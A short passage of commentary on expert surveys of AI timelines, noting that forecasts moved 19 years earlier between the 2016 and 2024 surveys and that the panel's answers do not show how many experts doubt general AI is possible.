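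The forecast for every task moved 19 years closer between the 2016 and 2024 surveys. Researchers already knew that brains exist, so they must have changed their minds for other reasons, most obviously the progress of AI systems. We also can't tell from the panel's answers how many experts doubt that general AI is possible, because the remaining 20 percent may also cover a missing idea, a war or a decision to stop.
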